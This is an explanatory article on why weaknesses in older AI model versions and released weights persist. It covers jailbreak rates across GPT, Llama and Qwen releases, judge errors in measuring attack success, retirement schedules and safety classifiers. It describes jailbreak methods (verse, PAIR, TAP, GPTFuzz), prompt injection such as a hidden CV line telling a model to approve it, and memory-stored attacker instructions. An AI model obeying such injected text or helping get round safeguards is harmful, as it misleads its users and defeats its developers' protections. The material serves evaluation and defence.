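# Unpatched vulnerabilities in older AI models and released weights

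## What does it mean to patch an AI model?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a small piece of text. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers set during training. A large model has many billions of them. Developers first train a model on a vast body of text, then fine-tune it in a shorter stage on examples of how it should respond and which requests it should refuse. People keep finding ways around that training, and developers respond with new models, filters and changes to their products. These responses are usually called "patches", a term from ordinary software. The term fits some of them much better than others, and that difference determines what happens to the older model in which a weakness was first found.

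### Weights, versions and names

Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model and change it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from a Brussels think tank, uses "open-weight" for models whose weights anyone can download, modify and fine-tune. It distinguishes the term from "open source" because many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data or the code. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and customers send requests through an app or a programming interface and receive only the answers. A model can be both open-weight and hosted if its developer publishes the weights and also sells access.

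A model version, or snapshot, is one fixed set of weights released under a dated or numbered name. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the company never changes the weights behind an existing name and releases improved versions under new names. Other names are pointers that a company can move from one model to another. Google offers a "latest" name for some of its Gemini models and changes the model behind it with each release, after two weeks' notice by email. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that the company moved the name chat-latest to a new snapshot at least four times between June and November 2026.

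When a fix comes out, a company's customers who asked for the pointer therefore get the new weights automatically, while those who asked for a fixed name keep the old ones. Providers recommend fixed names for finished products, and Anthropic's *Models overview* gave consistent behaviour as the reason. The advice is sensible, but products that follow it keep using models with old weaknesses.

A derivative model is one made by fine-tuning, merging or compressing another model's weights. A hospital might fine-tune a downloaded model on its own documents, or a hobbyist might compress one to fit a laptop. The result is a separate file, so the original developer's later work doesn't reach it unless its maker starts again from newer weights. Some derivatives stay on the provider's servers. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, customers can keep using the models they fine-tuned there until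 the company retires the base model.

### Four kinds of vulnerability, and where a fix can go

A vulnerability is a repeatable way to make a model, or the product around it, do what its developer meant to prevent. The best-known kind is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) reports that researchers in Italy got past the safety controls of 31 AI systems by putting their requests into verse. One of the researchers, Piercosma Bisconti, said poetry is only one of many styles of rewording that work. Training a model to refuse such requests in verse therefore fixes only one form of the problem.

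In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them against its user's interest. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of recruiters who ask a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it, and the recruiters, who did nothing wrong, get a false result. (David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and wrote in December 2025.)

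A planted backdoor is a behaviour that someone has deliberately put into the weights, through the training data or by direct editing, and that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input. The remaining kind of flaw is an ordinary programming mistake in the product around the model. For example, an app might show one customer another customer's conversations, or fail to check the model's commands before running them.

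A developer can respond in five places:

- in the weights, by training a new version;
- in a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers;
- in the system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of every conversation;
- in the application code, which determines what the model can reach and what happens to its output;
- in the catalogue, by withdrawing the version.

Developers mostly rely on the weights and the classifier to stop jailbreaks. The system prompt is quicker to change but offers less protection, since it is part of the same text stream as the attacker's input. For prompt injection, David C recommends focusing on fixed rules in the application code that hold whatever the model produces. One such rule is that a model processing text from an outsider should have no more privileges than the outsider. Software that reads strangers' emails would then have no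 access to the company's payment system, for example, so a successful injection would gain the attacker little. A backdoor is in the weights, so the developer has to retrain or replace them; a classifier helps only where it catches the trigger or the resulting output. Fixing a product flaw requires changing the code but not the weights.

Withdrawing a model stops all four on the provider's own servers. This is usually slow because customers need time to switch models. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models, though it reserves the right to act faster for safety reasons.

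Some of these measures change how a product behaves while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic tells customers that the safety classifiers and other systems around a fixed set of weights can change over time, which may cause small differences in behaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug in how two of its models processed images, kept both names, and advised customers to rerun their tests. An old version can therefore gain some protection while its weights stay the same, but only where the provider controls the systems around them.

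### The comparison with software

SQL injection, an attack on websites that dates from the 1990s, shows what a good software patch can do. The attacker types database commands into a web form, and a carelessly written program passes them to the database, which runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so that the database never treats the text as an instruction. Software patches do fail, and many machines never receive them, but engineers can point to the lines that changed and argue from them that a particular attack no longer works.

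Fine-tuning repeatedly compares the model's output with the desired output and adjusts a great many weights by small amounts. Comparing the model files from before and after reveals altered numbers throughout, but not which of them are responsible for the fix. David C argues that prompt injection in particular is hard to fix because a language model only predicts the next token from all the text before it, whereas a database treats commands and data as different things. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate the attack.

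Because the change is so spread out, a new version can improve in one respect and get worse in another. In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of three model families. The 1106 release of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks better than the version before it, but it did worse than both the previous and the next version at resisting attempts to make it misclassify text or choose a false answer. The researchers tested the finished models from outside, so their results cannot show whether the safety training caused the losses.

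The closest equivalent to a software patch for an AI model is a small addition that leaves the weights unchanged. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) argue that major new versions are expensive and infrequent, which leaves models in use with known gaps. They train a short prefix that is added to the start of every input and steers the model towards the behaviour of a safer one. For Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, the prefix increased the number of parameters by 0.003%. They report improvements on toxicity, bias and refusal of harmful requests comparable to those of models with stronger safety training. Like a software patch, the prefix is small and easy to distribute, but anyone with the weights can run the model without it. As with any other fix to a model, developers have to test the prefix to find out how well it works.

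### Measuring whether a fix worked

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that a specified judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for certain words, or another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that many published comparisons of these rates do not support the conclusions researchers draw from them.

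Part of the trouble is that many studies try each harmful request several times and count it as a success if any attempt gets through. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and K at 392, that comes to 98%. The 392 comes from a real study that allowed its own method 392 answers per request and a rival method one, and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues put plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes the output more random, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on that model, with a somewhat different judge.

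If a patch cuts a jailbreak's success rate from 20% per attempt to 1%, a test with one attempt per request shows a twentyfold improvement, but an attacker who makes 392 attempts still succeeds 98% of the time. A jailbreak that never succeeds in testing may still work. If the true rate is 1%, a developer who makes 300 attempts has about a one in twenty chance of seeing no successes. Those attempts also cover only the attacks that the developer thought of.

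The judge also makes errors. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes, and f the share of failures that it wrongly labels as successes. The measured rate is then, on average, tα + f(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. These figures imply that t = 0.90 and f = 0.30 for the first system, and t = 0.76 and f = 0.16 for the second. The judge's error rates may well differ in this way between an old and a new version of a model, because a new version often words its refusals differently. Other researchers had already noticed that their judges often mistook one kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they rarely saw with other models.

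The choice of requests matters too. In one test set, ten requests represented political activities that OpenAI prohibits, but Chouldechova and colleagues found only one where compliance would clearly break the policy.

Finally, the rate depends on the attacker's effort and access, so it can be low for casual attempts and high for a patient attacker. Someone who holds the weights can run an automated search against them for hundreds of steps per request. A customer of a hosted model can only send text, and the provider may notice the failed attempts and close the account.

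### Five claims that people run together

When people say that nobody can patch an old model, they may mean any of five things, and each needs its own evidence:

- The old version is still vulnerable. To check this, a tester runs the attack on the old version as people now use it.
- The new version has the same flaw. This calls for a test of the new version, with rewordings as well as the original attack.
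- Derivatives inherit the flaw. Testers have to examine the derivatives themselves, since further training may have changed the behaviour.
- Old weights help to attack other models. Here the question is transfer: whether an attack developed on one model succeeds on another.
- The capability behind the flaw is still there. A model may refuse to explain something and still hold the knowledge, so a test of refusals cannot answer this one.

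Any of these can be true when the others are false. For example, a new version may resist every known jailbreak but keep the full capability those jailbreaks exposed, and an old version may be easy to jailbreak but useless for attacking a different company's model.

*You can't patch yesterday's AI*, a forum post by Mcmurchie (2026), shows how easy it is to confuse a model's refusals with its capabilities. Mcmurchie found older models easy to jailbreak, and concludes that today's strongest models will one day give dangerous biological help to anyone who wants it. That conclusion is about capabilities, but his evidence is about refusals in old versions. It also depends on someone releasing comparable weights. The conclusion may turn out to be right, but the ease of jailbreaking old models does not establish it.

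### A worked case

A hypothetical developer runs version A of a model on its own servers and has also published A's weights. After a researcher reports a jailbreak, the developer trains version B to refuse the request and builds a classifier to screen requests and answers.

| Copy of the model | Weights | Classifier | The reported jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on the provider's servers, classifier off | Same as before | None | Works as often as before |
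| A on the provider's servers, classifier on | Same as before | Screens requests and answers | Fails when the classifier catches it; otherwise works as before |
| Downloaded copy of A | Same, unless the holder alters them | None, unless the holder adds one | Works as often as before |
| Fine-tune of A | Altered by its maker for other purposes | Depends on who runs it | May work more or less often than on A; needs its own test |
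| B on the provider's servers | New | On, if the provider applies it to B | Should work less often; the developer has to measure how much |

The same jailbreak can succeed much more often on one copy of A than on another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it succeeds in 40% of attempts against A's weights, and the classifier misses one in twenty of those successes. The success rate through the provider's servers is then 2% per attempt. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts still has an 87% chance of at least one success, unless the provider closes the account first. On the downloaded copy, the rate is 40% per attempt, and there is no account to close. A tester who reports on "version A" without stating which copy they tested and whether the classifier was on could truthfully give either rate.

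The row for the fine-tune is the hardest to fill in. Its maker may have trained it only on harmless data such as customer-service transcripts, but Özcan and colleagues point to research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards, in ways that standard tests often missed. The fine-tune may therefore be easier to jailbreak than A.

If the developer withdraws A, both hosted copies go out of service, but the downloaded copy remains usable because nobody can recall released weights. Its holder can keep looking for new attacks against A in private and then try them on B, so the success rate of attacks on B may come to depend on a file the developer no longer controls.

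## Do new versions keep the weaknesses of earlier ones?

Several research groups have run the same attacks on successive versions of a model. Newer models are generally harder to jailbreak than older ones, but some releases lost resistance that the previous release had gained. No one has solved the problem. Davies reported in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that his team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, had jailbroken every model it tried.

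### The first comparisons

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one test, they asked each version sensitive questions inside a role-play jailbreak. The June version of GPT-4 resisted the jailbreak much better than the March version, answering 31% of the questions instead of 78%, but GPT-3.5 barely improved, going from 100% to 96%.

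Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *"Do Anything Now"*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online during 2023. The five most effective succeeded about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. The researchers singled out that prompt because it worked so well, so its time online doesn't show how long a typical jailbreak lasts. Most of the others may have stopped working much sooner.

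### Ten OpenAI releases under three attacks

Liu and colleagues made a much broader comparison. They tested ten releases of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, thirteen Llama models from Meta and ten Qwen models from Alibaba. For jailbreaks they used a set of forbidden questions and three automated methods, all of which need only the access that an ordinary customer has:

- GPTFuzz starts from jailbreak templates written by people, changes them at random and checks which changes work.
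- PAIR has one language model write a jailbreak, look at the target's answer and rewrite the jailbreak accordingly.
- TAP works in a similar way but explores several lines of rewriting at once, and a further model screens the candidates before the target receives them.

The researchers ran each test three times and used GPT-4 as the judge. They report the share of questions each version rejected, both when asked plainly and under attack. The averages for the OpenAI models are below. Each version's name includes its release date as month and day.

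| Version | Plain question | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 0613 | 71% | 14% | 25% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5, 1106 | 100% | 56% | 36% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5, 0125 | 98% | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4, 0613 | 54% | 21% | 50% | 63% |
| GPT-4, 1106 | 91% | 34% | 55% | 69% |
| GPT-4, 0125 | 85% | 54% | 68% | 79% |
| GPT-4, 0409 | 69% | 14% | 63% | 72% |
| GPT-4o, 0513 | 54% | 22% | 11% | 21% |
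| GPT-4o, 0806 | 68% | 46% | 22% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, 1120 | 72% | 55% | 23% | 35% |

The November 2023 release of GPT-3.5 (1106) resisted all three attack methods better than any other GPT-3.5 release. The next release, in January 2024, lost nearly all of that gain. It still rejected 98% of the plain questions, so a tester who used only those questions would have seen almost no difference between the two releases.

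GPT-4 became more resistant to jailbreaks over three releases and then less resistant. Its rejection rate under GPTFuzz fell from 54% to 14% between January and April 2024, leaving the newest version with a lower rate than the oldest. Only GPT-4o became more resistant with each release under every method. Liu and colleagues think OpenAI would inevitably have worked on jailbreaks once they became a prominent topic in 2024, but the researchers could not see how the company trained its models.

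GPT-4o's steady gains also began from a low point. The last GPT-4 release rejected 63% of the questions under PAIR, and the first GPT-4o release, about a month later, rejected 11%. Over the next six months, that rose to 23%. Customers who moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o therefore got a model that was much easier to jailbreak with PAIR, and it remained so through the last release in the study.

Liu and colleagues also calculate a performance drop rate, which is the difference between the plain and attacked rejection rates divided by the plain rate. The rejection rates themselves are a better guide, because the drop rate can mislead. If a version rejects few plain questions, its rejection rate can't fall far. The first GPT-4 release has a negative drop under TAP, since it rejected 54% of the questions when they were asked plainly and 63% when they were put inside a jailbreak prompt.

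Customers did not automatically get the most resistant version either. Liu and colleagues note that OpenAI's general name for GPT-3.5 pointed to the June 2023 release until 16 February 2024. It then moved to the January 2024 release, so anyone who relied on the general name skipped the November version. The general name for GPT-4 still pointed to its June 2023 release, the weakest of the four under PAIR and TAP.

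### Gains in one place and losses in another

The same November release of GPT-3.5 did worst in the misclassification tests. The researchers asked a model to sort text into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. They then altered the instructions or the text with misspellings, synonyms or irrelevant sentences that a person would ignore. With unaltered reviews, the November release was right 19% of the time, compared with 87% for the release before it and 74% for the one after. With altered instructions, those figures fell to 4%, 56% and 43%.

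The 19% figure is well below what random guessing would achieve, since the task has two possible answers and a guessing model would get about half of them right. Liu and colleagues checked the outputs and found that this version often did not keep to the required answer format. Much of the reported loss of robustness is therefore probably a failure to follow formatting instructions. That failure matters to a company whose software reads those answers, but it is weak evidence that the model had become easier to deceive.

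The researchers suspected that safety work had caused the losses, so they tested this on a small open-weight model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2. They fine-tuned it on about 20,000 safety examples. Its rejection rate rose from 17% to 86% under PAIR, from 16% to 91% under TAP, and from 14% to 44% under GPTFuzz. Its accuracy on the film reviews fell from 84% to 52%, close to chance. It also did worse on two of the other four tasks, and better on the two others, where it had started very low. This is direct evidence that safety training can damage unrelated abilities, though it comes from one small model and one set of training data. OpenAI's own training may well improve safety without such large losses elsewhere.

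GPT-4o became more robust to jailbreaks over successive releases but did not improve on misclassification tests. On one task, which asks whether a passage contains the answer to a question, its accuracy with altered instructions fell from 89% to 88% and then 83%.

### Llama and Qwen

The small Qwen models are the clearest example of a weakness surviving an apparent fix. Across four generations, from Qwen1.5 to Qwen3, the share of plain forbidden questions that the model rejected rose from 25% to 91%. Under automated attacks, the rejection rate barely changed, going from 16% to 18% with PAIR, 18% to 19% with TAP, and 12% to 14% with GPTFuzz. Alibaba had evidently taught the newer model to reject harmful questions in their ordinary form without making it much more resistant to these attacks.

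The largest Qwen models did even worse under two of the three attack methods. Between Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5, their rejection rate for plain questions rose from 22% to 92%, but it fell from 35% to 15% under PAIR and from 36% to 21% under TAP. Under GPTFuzz, it rose from 9% to 24%.

The Llama results are harder to interpret because the study mixes chat models with base models, which have not been trained to respond to users. The original Llama was a base model, yet the study records it as rejecting at least 97% of the plain questions at every size. A base model is very unlikely to refuse that often, so it probably rambled or repeated the question, and the judge recorded the lack of useful content as a rejection.

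It makes more sense to compare only the chat models. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, neither the smallest nor the largest model improved under all three attacks. The smallest improved under PAIR (43% to 59%) and TAP (56% to 68%) but declined under GPTFuzz (76% to 68%). The largest improved under PAIR (43% to 50%), changed little under GPTFuzz and declined under TAP (57% to 47%).

The paper appeared in a journal in March 2026, but all the models it covers are old. The newest OpenAI release dates from November 2024, and Llama 3 is from the same year. The study is good evidence that a later version can be weaker than an earlier one, but it cannot show how often this happens with models companies release now.

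### How the judge affects the comparison

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a reason in *JailMeter* to be cautious about the exact rates. They collected 330 answers to jailbreaks, leaving out obvious refusals, and had people decide whether each one fully answered the harmful question. They then compared several automated judges with those decisions. One of the judges uses instructions from an earlier benchmark, JailbreakRadar, which is also where Liu and colleagues got their judging instructions.

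That judge found almost every real success, but only 24% of the successes it reported were real. The published figures imply that it counted 305 successes where people had found 73. It counts any relevant content as a success, whereas Huang and colleagues require an answer that would satisfy the person asking.

Huang and colleagues ran the judge under different conditions, using GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model than the GPT-4 that Liu and colleagues used, and a collection made up entirely of difficult cases. Even so, some of the attacks that the older study counted as successful probably produced nothing useful to an attacker. The ranking of versions may still be right if the judge overcounts equally for each, but neither study checked this.

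### Newer comparisons

Huang and colleagues then ran their own comparison of four Llama and eight GPT models, arranged by release date. They tested the models with 11 jailbreak methods and 60 harmful questions, ten in each of six categories. A small model trained to imitate their full judging system scored the answers. It had agreed with the human decisions on 95% of the 330 test cases.

In one study, attacks succeeded less often on newer models, and the trend was particularly clear within a model family. This seems to conflict with the ups and downs that Liu and colleagues recorded. The stricter definition of success and the choice of models may each explain part of the difference.

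The attacks also differ. In the older study, PAIR and TAP refined their prompts using the target model's answers. To save money and keep conditions equal, Huang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat or GPT-4o-mini wherever a method needed a model to develop its prompts, then tried those prompts on all 12 targets. The newest models therefore faced prompts developed on other, often older, models. The decline may partly reflect better safety training and partly prompts that fitted the new targets less well.

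In the same results, smaller models sometimes resisted complicated jailbreaks better than large ones because they could not follow the instructions and produced something incoherent. A more capable successor can follow them, so an improvement in general ability may expose a weakness that the older model's limited ability had hidden.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has tested more recent models. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave 264 harmful prompts to eight open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They tried each prompt in its plain form and then in versions transformed by known jailbreaks. The results cover 11 jailbreaks, because their judge could not handle a twelfth. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% with the plain prompts to 18.7% with the transformed ones.

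An earlier edition of the benchmark reported a gap of 19.8 points, but Maple and colleagues warn against concluding from the difference that models have become more than twice as resistant, because they changed the models, prompts, attacks and judge between the two editions. Individual models also varied widely around the average. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, while three of the five large ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when asked plainly.

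The benchmark compares different models, not successive versions of one model, so it cannot show whether new versions keep the weaknesses of earlier ones. It does show that published jailbreaks still work on some current models. Maple and colleagues could not always reproduce the success rates reported in the papers that introduced the attacks. They suggest that models from a few years ago may have been more susceptible, but they also cite differences in how researchers define success.

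### Three public claims of persistence

In May 2025, researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel drew press coverage by claiming that an old jailbreak could still trick most chatbots. Their paper, *Dark LLMs* (Fire, Elbazis and colleagues, 2025), reports a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many questions and models. It states that the jailbreak's main idea had been public for more than seven months when the researchers found many leading models still vulnerable. They considered the companies' responses to their warnings inadequate. OpenAI told the Guardian that its o1 model could reason about the company's safety policies and was more resilient as a result.

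This is an academic claim about a flaw that lies mainly in the weights, in what the models had learned to refuse. The idea behind the attack persisted, but an attacker could reword it, so the report does not establish that the original text still worked. "Many" of the tested models is also not a success rate, so it doesn't show whether the newer models were harder to break than their predecessors.

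In November 2025, Tenable, a company that sells security products, published seven weaknesses and attack techniques against ChatGPT under the name HackedGPT. Its researchers had found them while ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, and they reported that several still worked with GPT-5. Tenable said OpenAI had already fixed some of them.

Most of the techniques depended on ChatGPT's browsing and memory features. A web page could carry hidden instructions, a check on links could let an unsafe one through, and the memory feature could store an attacker's instruction for later conversations. The link check and memory handling are part of the application code, which stays in place when the company changes the model. The readiness to follow instructions found in a web page does depend on the weights, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 evidently shared it. Tenable's report is therefore good evidence that product flaws can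 outlast a change of model, but much weaker evidence that GPT-5 inherited anything from GPT-4o's training.

The third claim comes from SPLX, another security company, which reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o in its attack tests. SPLX sells this kind of testing, and it chose the attacks and scored the results itself, so the finding needs independent confirmation. It is plausible, since the first GPT-4o release did much worse than GPT-4 against the PAIR attack. But a lower overall score does not show that GPT-5 kept an old weakness. SPLX would have to show that the same attacks succeeded on both models, because an attack that succeeded only on GPT-5 would reveal a new weakness.

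### Why an old prompt is a poor test of a new version

The simplest way to check a fix is to send the old jailbreak prompt to the new version and see whether it still works. Repeated failures do not prove that even this one prompt has a success rate of zero. At the usual 95% confidence level, n independent failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 3/n, so after 100 failures the rate could still be about 3% (at that rate, the chance of 100 straight failures is 0.97^100, or about 5%).

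If an attack succeeds 0.5% of the time, a developer who makes 100 independent attempts has a 61% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who makes 1,000 has a 99.3% chance of at least one.

The 99.3% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. Liu and colleagues set the OpenAI models to a temperature of zero, which makes a model give nearly the same answer every time it receives the same text. An attacker would then gain very little by sending one failed prompt a thousand times, and would need a thousand variations. The figure therefore applies to a persistent attacker who varies his prompts and whose account the provider does not close.

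Replaying an old prompt against the new version estimates how often that prompt succeeds, and more attempts improve the estimate. But an attacker can use other prompts, so the developer needs to know the highest success rate among all the prompts an attacker could find with the time and money available. If the attacker knows the old prompt, that rate is at least as high as the old prompt's, and it may be far higher.

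After a fix, a model is especially likely to be more vulnerable than a replay of the old jailbreak prompt indicates, because the developer knew about that prompt. A model can learn to recognise the style of a known jailbreak without getting better at recognising the harmful request inside it, and it would then pass a replay test easily. Maple and colleagues suggest this may be why some models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. They add that a model trained this way may also reject harmless requests written in the familiar style. MLCommons does not publish the exact attacks in its benchmark, to make this kind of tuning harder.

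The Qwen2 experiment illustrates how much results can depend on the choice of attack. After the same safety training, the model rejected 91% of the questions under TAP and 44% under GPTFuzz. A developer who tested only with TAP would have thought the problem largely solved. Liu and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether the gains in new versions are general or specific to certain classes of attack.

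Davies measures how long his team needs to find a universal jailbreak, which is closer to the attacker's real task. By this he means a method that consistently gets accurate harmful information out of a model over many exchanges. He compares two models released six months apart. The first took about 10 minutes, with a public attack the team already knew. The second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

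He calls the measure rough, and the two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 10 minutes exclude the time somebody else had already spent inventing the first attack. But the figures show what a replay of known attacks misses. A replay might have recorded the second model as a complete success for the developer, yet that model also failed after the team had worked on it for hours.

The added resistance was also narrow. Davies reports that his team needed about five hours to get one model to help with the kinds of biological misuse its developer had specifically guarded against, but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Across different providers' latest models, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours. He attributes the progress mainly to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers and additional training, and found that more capable models were only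 slightly more robust. A new version is therefore likely to be more resistant to the particular dangers its developer has worked on, but customers cannot assume the same for other harmful requests.

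## Are older hosted versions still available, and do they get the fix?

Providers usually keep older versions available for months or years after releasing a successor, so customers can keep using a version with known weaknesses even if the new one fixes them. The provider can still protect the older version, because it controls the classifiers and other software around the weights, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it has done so.

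### How long old versions stay on sale

OpenAI can remove a model from one product and keep it in another, as with GPT-5.5, which it released in April 2026. It moved ChatGPT's Medium, High and Extra High reasoning options from GPT-5.5 to a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but kept a faster form of GPT-5.5 as the default for everyday answers. In *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?*, posted on OpenAI's forum, ShaggyBeats complained that the switch came without warning. GPT-5.5 was then due to leave ChatGPT in October 2026 but remain available through OpenAI's programming interface (API). In mid-November, OpenAI still had no API shutdown date for it.

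OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 and leave the API unchanged. The model's August and November 2024 snapshots stay in the API until 14 January 2027, eleven months longer. Both did badly under the PAIR attack in tests by Liu and colleagues. OpenAI may have added classifiers around them since then, but the weights are the same.

The June 2023 release of GPT-4 lasted even longer, for more than three years. OpenAI gave 23 October 2026 as its last day in the API in an email that a customer reposted as *Deprecation notice*.

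Anthropic retires models faster. It promises at least 60 days' notice, according to its *Model deprecations*, and it retired Claude Opus 4.1 exactly a year after the date in the model's name. Even so, customers could choose between Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 in early December 2026, and Anthropic had promised not to retire Fable 5 before June 2027.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, and a year later Google's *Gemini deprecations* listed 16 October 2026 as the earliest possible shutdown date. Companies can withdraw preview models, which they release for early testing, much sooner. Google withdrew its preview of Gemini 3 Pro after less than four months.

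Cloud companies resell developers' models on their own schedules, so a developer's dates alone don't show whether a model is still available. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, resells models through a service called Bedrock, and its *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* tells Bedrock customers to ignore developers' published dates and go by AWS's. The table compares several models, using AWS's schedule from November 2026 and Microsoft's from June.

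| Model | Leaves the developer's own API | Leaves a reseller |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 21 July 2025 | 27 November 2026 (AWS, Canada) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | 8 January 2027 (AWS) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | 8 April 2027 (AWS) |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 release | 14 January 2027 | 1 October 2026 (Microsoft) |
| GPT-5 | 11 December 2026 | 6 February 2027 (Microsoft) |
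| GPT-5.5 | No date by mid-November 2026 | 23 April 2027 (Microsoft) |

Claude 3 Sonnet was therefore on sale in one region for 16 months after Anthropic stopped serving it. Retirement dates can differ even within one company. A customer asked in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* why one Google service listed a retirement date for that model and another listed none.

Some resellers restrict who can use a model in its last months. On AWS, new customers can't adopt a model once it enters its Legacy period, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using it. Microsoft generally closes a model to new customers 12 months after launch and retires it at 18 months. These rules exist to manage capacity and migration, but they also make it harder for an attacker to open a new account just to reach an old version.

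Retirement also has exceptions. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity so they can keep using a model after its shutdown date. AWS's *Model lifecycle*, which covers models launched since September 2026, allows private arrangements between a customer and the model's provider.

OpenAI retires customers' fine-tuned models along with the base model. Under Microsoft's June schedule, however, a fine-tune of the August 2024 release of GPT-4o could run until October 2027, a year after the base model retires. Existing customers could also train new fine-tunes under that schedule until at least April 2027, so a company could build a new product that year on weights from 2024.

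### Storing a model and serving it

A company can keep a retired model's weights even though the model no longer answers requests. In 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of future models that see significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi wrote that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

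Storing a model takes disk space, but serving it takes computers kept running with the weights in memory, which the company could use for a newer model. Anthropic says it retires models because it needs this capacity. It hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

While a retired model's weights are only in storage, nobody can jailbreak the model because nobody can send it requests. The weakness would matter again if the company put the model back into service or if someone stole the weights. The company could put its current classifiers in front of the model, but a thief would have the weights without them.

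Anthropic acknowledges that when models are retired, researchers also lose access to models they need for comparative studies. Once the last service drops a version, outsiders can't rerun an old jailbreak test on it to check the original result, or test it with newer methods.

### Protecting an old version without retraining it

A safety classifier estimates how likely a request or answer is to be harmful, and the system blocks the exchange if the estimate passes a threshold. The provider can retrain the classifier without changing the main model and use the same classifier for several versions. An old model can then get a fix that the developer built long after training the model.

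The provider chooses the classifier's threshold, and lowering it means the classifier misses fewer harmful requests but blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes deliberately using this trade-off to create what the company calls a safety margin. Its cybersecurity classifiers block harmful requests, ambiguous ones and some that are probably harmless. An attacker who finds a small gap in the classifier is then likely to get an answer only to a probably harmless request. However, the classifiers also block requests from many legitimate users.

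A classifier also goes out of date. Piet and colleagues (2025) measured this in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using real, dated conversations between users and language models collected over ten months. These included both jailbreak attempts and ordinary requests. The researchers could therefore train a detector on early conversations and test it on later ones, just as a provider's detector must classify conversations that came after its training data.

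Detectors trained once did worse against newer jailbreaks. Retraining a detector every week on the latest conversations, using its own judgements as labels instead of new human ones, cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%. This was at a setting that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests.

The detector could improve by learning from its own answers because the jailbreaks people share and reuse change slowly. A new variant usually resembles older ones closely enough for the detector to recognise many examples of it and learn its new features from them. With a jailbreak in a completely new style, the detector would have no recognised examples to learn from.

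For that case the researchers tried a second method. They combined a suspicious prompt with questions already known to be harmful and checked whether the model started answering them. This method missed more jailbreaks overall (4.1%) than the retrained detector, but it caught some unfamiliar ones that the detector had missed.

These results come from one collection of conversations, and an attacker who works in private against a particular provider would leave fewer examples to learn from. Even a low false-alarm rate can also mean many false alarms. At 0.1%, a hypothetical service with ten million harmless requests a day would wrongly flag 10,000 of them.

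For an old model version, regularly retraining the classifier matters more than merely having one. If the provider stops updating the classifier when it releases a newer model, the old version's weights and classifier both stay fixed while attackers keep learning. But if the provider puts its latest classifier in front of every version, the old version can become harder to exploit over time.

Providers say little about which of these they do. The retirement policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, AWS and Microsoft set dates and notice periods but contain no general promise to add new safeguards to old versions. A company may add them without announcing it, and Anthropic's warning that its classifiers can change would include such changes.

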